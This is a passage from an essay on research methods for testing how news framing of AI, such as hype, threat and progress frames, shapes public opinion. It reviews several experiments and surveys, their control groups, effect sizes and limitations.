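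A count can't settle this dispute, because it combines sentences that serve different purposes. Suppose one reporter copies from a press release that a chatbot "understands your customers", another writes that a chatbot "thinks" it is still 2023, and a columnist writes that a chatbot "knows how to flatter a fool". The first sentence spreads hype, the second is shorthand and the third is criticism, but coders would mark all three yes for thought, and a share such as 8.8 per cent would include all of them. Coders could sort them by purpose, but they would have to infer it from the rest of the article, and would probably agree less often than they do on whether a mental verb is present.

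A count also can't show whether a description is accurate. "The agent wanted to finish the task" gets the same code whether or not the agent has desires. To determine whether it does, researchers would have to study the agent and decide what counts as a desire, and the answer may differ between a chatbot from 2022 and an agent from 2026. The complaint about blame is easier to check because it doesn't depend on whether the AI has desires. For each article that presents an AI system as the one acting, a coder can record whether the writer also names the company behind it and describes the company's decisions.

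## Testing whether frames change readers' opinions

Critics of phrases like "ChatGPT knows" worry that readers will take them literally. Counting the phrases doesn't show what readers believe, so researchers have to ask them, but they sometimes skip this step. Graves-Sandriman, for example, writes that the way journalists frame a technology "is often mirrored" in the opinions of their audience. The evidence cited includes *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), an experiment in which people read a sentence or two about AI and then gave their opinion of it. The experiment did not compare news coverage with public opinion.

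Much the same team later made that comparison in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022). They coded 114 American news stories about AI from March to October 2020 and found social progress frames in 55 per cent and Pandora's box frames in 33 per cent. They also asked 1,936 Americans for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Only 9 per cent mentioned social progress, while 13 per cent mentioned something like Pandora's box, the reverse of the order in the news. Another 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Many people answered in a word or two, so these shares probably understate how many hold either view.

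### How a framing experiment works

To test whether the cheating lead makes readers more willing to block ChatGPT at universities, a researcher can run an experiment in which a computer randomly assigns each participant a text. With enough participants, the groups will be similar in age, politics and previous opinion of ChatGPT. If their answers after reading differ by more than chance would usually produce, the researcher can attribute the difference to the text. Comparing the two newspapers' existing readers wouldn't show this, because people who already dislike chatbots may prefer the first newspaper.

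If 55 per cent of people who read the cheating lead want to block ChatGPT, and 40 per cent of those who read the old-question lead do, the researcher still needs a control group that read neither lead to tell how much each one changed opinions. If 52 per cent of the control group want the block, the cheating lead raised support by 3 points and the old-question lead lowered it by 12.

If the control group reads nothing, the researcher can't separate the effect of a frame from the effect of reading about AI at all. A plain report that sixty students used ChatGPT for an essay would be a better baseline, though no text is entirely free of framing.

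A pilot survey in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) shows why tests of frames need a control group. The institute, an American organisation that tests public messages, had 250 people answer nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions of it, and answer the same questions again. Their scores improved, and the institute concluded that seeing any definition improves understanding. But everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the questions a second time. The definitions also nearly gave away the answer to one question, whether AI is designed to search for patterns in data. The institute's main experiments, which involved 7,867 people and ended in March 2023, did include a group that read no message.

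Researchers should measure opinions straight after reading and again some weeks later, since a 15-point gap that shrinks to 3 points in a fortnight matters much less than one that lasts. But participants drop out between surveys, and Brewer and colleagues reached only 62 per cent of theirs again after six months. If the readers an article alarmed most are the most likely to answer the second survey, the effect will seem to last longer than it did.

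### When a frame brings in new information

The hardest part of these tests is changing the frame without changing anything else. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had 862 people in Germany read an article about a medical chatbot. All versions described a study in which health professionals compared the chatbot's answers to 195 patients' questions with doctors' answers, and preferred the chatbot's in 79 per cent of cases.

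Each version then had one of two framing paragraphs, which Silva Luna and colleagues published in full. The progress paragraph promises faster access to medical information, answers that fit the individual patient, and lower costs. The risk paragraph warns that chatbots can invent facts, that data protection is often inadequate, and that it is often unclear who is liable for wrong advice.

Someone who trusts chatbots less after reading the risk paragraph may have responded to its emphasis, or may have learned from it that chatbots make things up. Cacciatore and colleagues object to this mixing of framing and persuasion. An equivalence version would have kept the facts the same and told half the participants that the professionals did not prefer the chatbot's answer in 21 per cent of cases.

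An experimenter who wants to study emphasis frames can at least measure what the new information contributes. The two leads about the sixty students differ in whom people blame and in whether the reader learns that the question is nine years old. Varying these separately gives four texts. In the version with students blaming lecturers but no mention of the question's age, the students would complain only that the question was a poor one. The results (invented) might look like this:

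| Share who want to block ChatGPT | Age of the question omitted | Age of the question mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturers blame the chatbot | 55% | 45% |
| Students blame the lecturers | 50% | 40% |

The original leads are the top left and bottom right cells, which are 15 points apart. The fact about the question's age accounts for 10 of those points, and the change of accuser accounts for the other 5. Even those 5 points may be partly due to persuasion, because the students' complaint is an argument that some readers will find convincing.

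### One sentence and two pictures

Bingaman and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2020 with the same 1,936 Americans whose first thoughts about AI Brewer and colleagues later analysed. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and a quarter read nothing more. A second group also read that some people think AI can make us safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A third read instead that some think it brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". The rest read both sentences. Participants then rated their support for developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers combined into a score from 0 to 4.

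| Text | Participants | Average support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 469 | 2.50 |
| Social progress sentence | 504 | 2.59 |
| Pandora's box sentence | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both sentences | 473 | 2.55 |

Only the difference between the progress group and the Pandora's box group was statistically significant. It was about a sixth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely opinions spread (Cohen's d = 0.17). By a rough calculation, a randomly chosen person from the progress group would be more favourable to AI than one from the Pandora's box group about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

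Neither sentence changed opinions detectably compared with the control group, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. Each moved the average by 0.09 points. Reliably detecting a shift that small would take roughly 1,600 people per group, about three times as many as the experiment had.

The researchers also varied the pictures. Participants saw no picture, an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, two friendly-looking robots, or the killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the smart speaker and read the progress sentence, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the killer machines and read the Pandora's box sentence.

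That half-point gap is probably an overestimate. It is the difference between the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people each, and chance alone would usually separate the extremes of so many small groups by about 0.3 points. The interaction was significant, and the extremes fell where one would expect, so I'd guess part of the gap is real. A new experiment with only those two combinations and more people in each would give a better estimate.

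### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI coverage argue that stories about the end of humanity divert attention from existing harms, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups.

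The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |

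Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. If all were false, three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the two results in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remained significant, but the rise on Study 3's ten-point scale for existential harm did not.

Distraction would appear as negative numbers in the lower three rows, which contain only one. That result fell just short of significance after correction (p = 0.051), and Study 3 did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi report "no consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. The two results for impact differ by more than chance would usually produce. In Study 2, half the participants were British, and each participant rated one statement about immediate harms instead of all of them. Either difference may explain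 the gap. Distraction could still occur in some settings.

A larger difficulty is that ratings don't require participants to choose between risks. A participant can give extinction and biased algorithms 8 out of 10 each, but a front page has room for one lead story and a parliamentary committee has limited hours. The critics worry about journalists and legislators as much as about the public. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which do require a choice, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. Asking people to divide a fixed research budget between risks would test the critics' complaint more directly.

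In all three studies, people worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones. This fits the argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, for which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They argue that extinction stories have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of them work for campaign organisations that have to choose a message, so a test by researchers without that interest would be useful.

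### Describing a chatbot as human or as a machine

In addition to the framing paragraph, two thirds of the participants in Silva Luna and colleagues' experiment read a paragraph describing the medical chatbot. One version described a warm chatbot that made patients feel understood, and another described a precise, objective and tireless one.

According to the abstract, progress framing increased trust in AI, but the estimated increase of 0.43 on a seven-point scale applies only to people whose article did not describe the chatbot. The table gives the effect of the progress paragraph compared with the risk paragraph for each version of the article, calculated from the published coefficients for a participant with average experience of AI.

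| Outcome (1–7) | No description | Human-like description | Machine-like description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.43 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Credibility | +0.27 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Usefulness | +0.35 | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Intention to use | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.19 |

The effect on trust averages about 0.14 across the three versions. We also can't tell from the 0.43 whether the progress paragraph raised trust or the risk paragraph lowered it, because everyone read one or the other.

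After the risk paragraph, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48. The human-like one raised it by 0.28, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. After the progress paragraph, neither description raised trust. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the descriptions reassured worried readers. That's plausible, but the machine-like description also contains claims that address those worries. It describes the chatbot as free of prejudice and fatigue and able to give evidence-based answers at any hour, which gave readers who believed it a reason to trust the chatbot.

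The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of wording such as "ChatGPT knows". A researcher could test this by changing only the phrasing, for example by giving half the participants "ChatGPT wrote the essays" and the other half "students used ChatGPT to write the essays". Both groups would then say how much blame the students, the university and OpenAI deserve. The sentences describe the same event, so a difference in blame would be hard to attribute to new information.

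In a second experiment, 868 people read an article about ChatGPT and labour shortages and then asked a chatbot about devices that connect brains to computers. Some used "Kai", which had a human portrait and a warm manner, and others used "InfoBot", which had a chip icon and a terse manner. People rated Kai as more like an acquaintance (by 0.54 on a five-point scale) but trusted it no more than InfoBot.

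The article's frame had no detectable direct effect in this experiment. Silva Luna and colleagues do report an indirect effect of about 0.05 points on the seven-point scale, in which the progress article reduced fear and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more. Random assignment supports only the claim that the article reduced fear. Fear itself was not randomly assigned, and people who frighten easily may trust machines less whatever they have read.

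The researchers also removed 180 of the 1,048 people who had finished the survey, because those people either never wrote to the chatbot or gave the same answer over and over. Removing people after they have read the article could bias the results. If the risk article discouraged its most frightened readers from talking to the chatbot, the analysis would leave out the people it affected most.

### Why an effect may shrink outside the laboratory

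According to Bingaman and colleagues, work by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that one frame by itself can shift opinion, while two opposing frames can cancel each other out. They add that not every later study agrees. In Bingaman and colleagues' own experiment, people who read both sentences scored 2.55, close to the control group's 2.50. This is consistent with cancelling, but the single sentences had moved people so little that there was hardly any effect to cancel.

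Most experiments remove this competition between frames. Someone who reads only the cheating lead can't weigh it against the students' reply, but a newspaper reader may see both on the same day. Participants also pay more attention than most readers. The FrameWorks Institute kept each message on the screen for at least 30 seconds, while someone scrolling through a news feed may look at a headline for two. Bingaman's team and Silva Luna's both measured opinions immediately, before any effect could fade.

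Framing effects can also depend on the source, according to Brewer and colleagues, who cite earlier framing research. Readers can discount claims in a newspaper they distrust, but "some say" doesn't name a source for them to distrust. In *The hype effect*, 622 Americans each watched one of ten versions of a video about AI, which differed in topic, tone, degree of hype and source. Hype had little direct effect on how credible scientists seemed. The credibility of journalists and sources depended more on viewers' attitudes to AI, their emotions and who had supplied the video. With about 62 people per version, though, a comparison of any two versions could not reliably detect differences smaller than about half a standard deviation, which is three times the effect that Bingaman and colleagues found.

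Other features of experiments lead them to underestimate the effects of frames. Bingaman and colleagues point out that a single sentence is a weak treatment, and real readers may see the same frame every week for years. Participants have also seen the frames before the experiment. When Silva Luna and colleagues recruited participants in August 2025, ChatGPT had been in the news for almost three years, so many of them must have read warnings before they saw the risk paragraph. An experiment of this kind estimates the effect of one more article on an attentive reader who sees no reply to it, so multiplying that estimate by the number of threat frames in a corpus would be a mistake.

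### What surveys of media use add

Surveys can follow people over months of ordinary reading. Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their 1,936 participants again in autumn 2020. People who had followed technology news nearly every day in March had become more favourable to AI than those who seldom followed it, by about 0.3 points on the same 0-to-4 scale. This estimate adjusts for their opinion in March and for education, income, party and other characteristics. Since most coverage was positive, the researchers see this as support for Chong and Druckman's "loudness hypothesis", the idea that the more frequent frame tends to influence opinion more.

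The 0.3-point difference is larger than the 0.18-point difference between readers of the two sentences in the experiment, perhaps because the effects of repeated reading added up. The researchers knew each person's opinion in March, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that supporters of AI merely read more about it. But people who work with computers may both follow technology news and warm to AI faster, and the researchers did not control for occupation. They also asked how often people followed technology news, not what they read, so they had to assume that heavy readers saw more progress frames.

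A 2022 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) showed the same link between attention to science and technology news and support for AI. Respondents with more education and higher incomes were also more supportive, which again makes it hard to isolate the effect of the news. The link may also be fairly weak. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), a survey analysis in the journal PNAS Nexus, media exposure predicted opinions of climate science much better than opinions of AI.

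The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that Americans had mixed views of AI, much as they did in 2022. ChatGPT had come out in between, and coverage of AI had multiplied. News frames may have little effect on public opinion, or warnings and promises may both have grown and offset each other. Two surveys three years apart can't distinguish between these explanations.

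### The frames people use themselves

Surveys usually ask people to react to ideas that the researcher has chosen. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) instead studies how people make sense of AI for themselves, using interviews with 57 AI professionals (30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023) and topic models of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts.

The interviewees adopted competing frames in three debates about AI. The first, about method, is whether engineers design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge as they add computing power. The second is about mind, with views ranging from AI as a mere tool to AI as something like a colleague or companion. The third is about morality, especially whether to speed up or slow down AI development. The interviewees used these frames to cope with practical difficulties, such as explaining their work to family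 or deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society.

Nisbet's list has a frame that fits the argument over speed, but probably none that fits the argument over method, which newspapers may rarely explain. Interviews are good for finding frames like this, but they don't measure how common a frame is among the public, and these interviewees were all professionals. The researchers also asked them about topics taken from the topic models, so the interviews don't show what people would have brought up unprompted, as Brewer and colleagues' open question does.

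A match between the interviews and the newspapers also does not show that the newspapers influenced the professionals. Journalists quote AI professionals, so the journalists may have picked up the frame from them.

A researcher could link readers to coverage more directly by asking panel members which outlets they read and coding the frames in those outlets between interviews. The researcher could then estimate how many threat and progress frames each person had seen, and check whether people who saw more threat frames became more worried. People remember their reading badly, so browsing records from volunteers would be more accurate than their own reports. Because readers choose their own newspapers, the researcher would also want to give some of them, at random, a free subscription to a different one.
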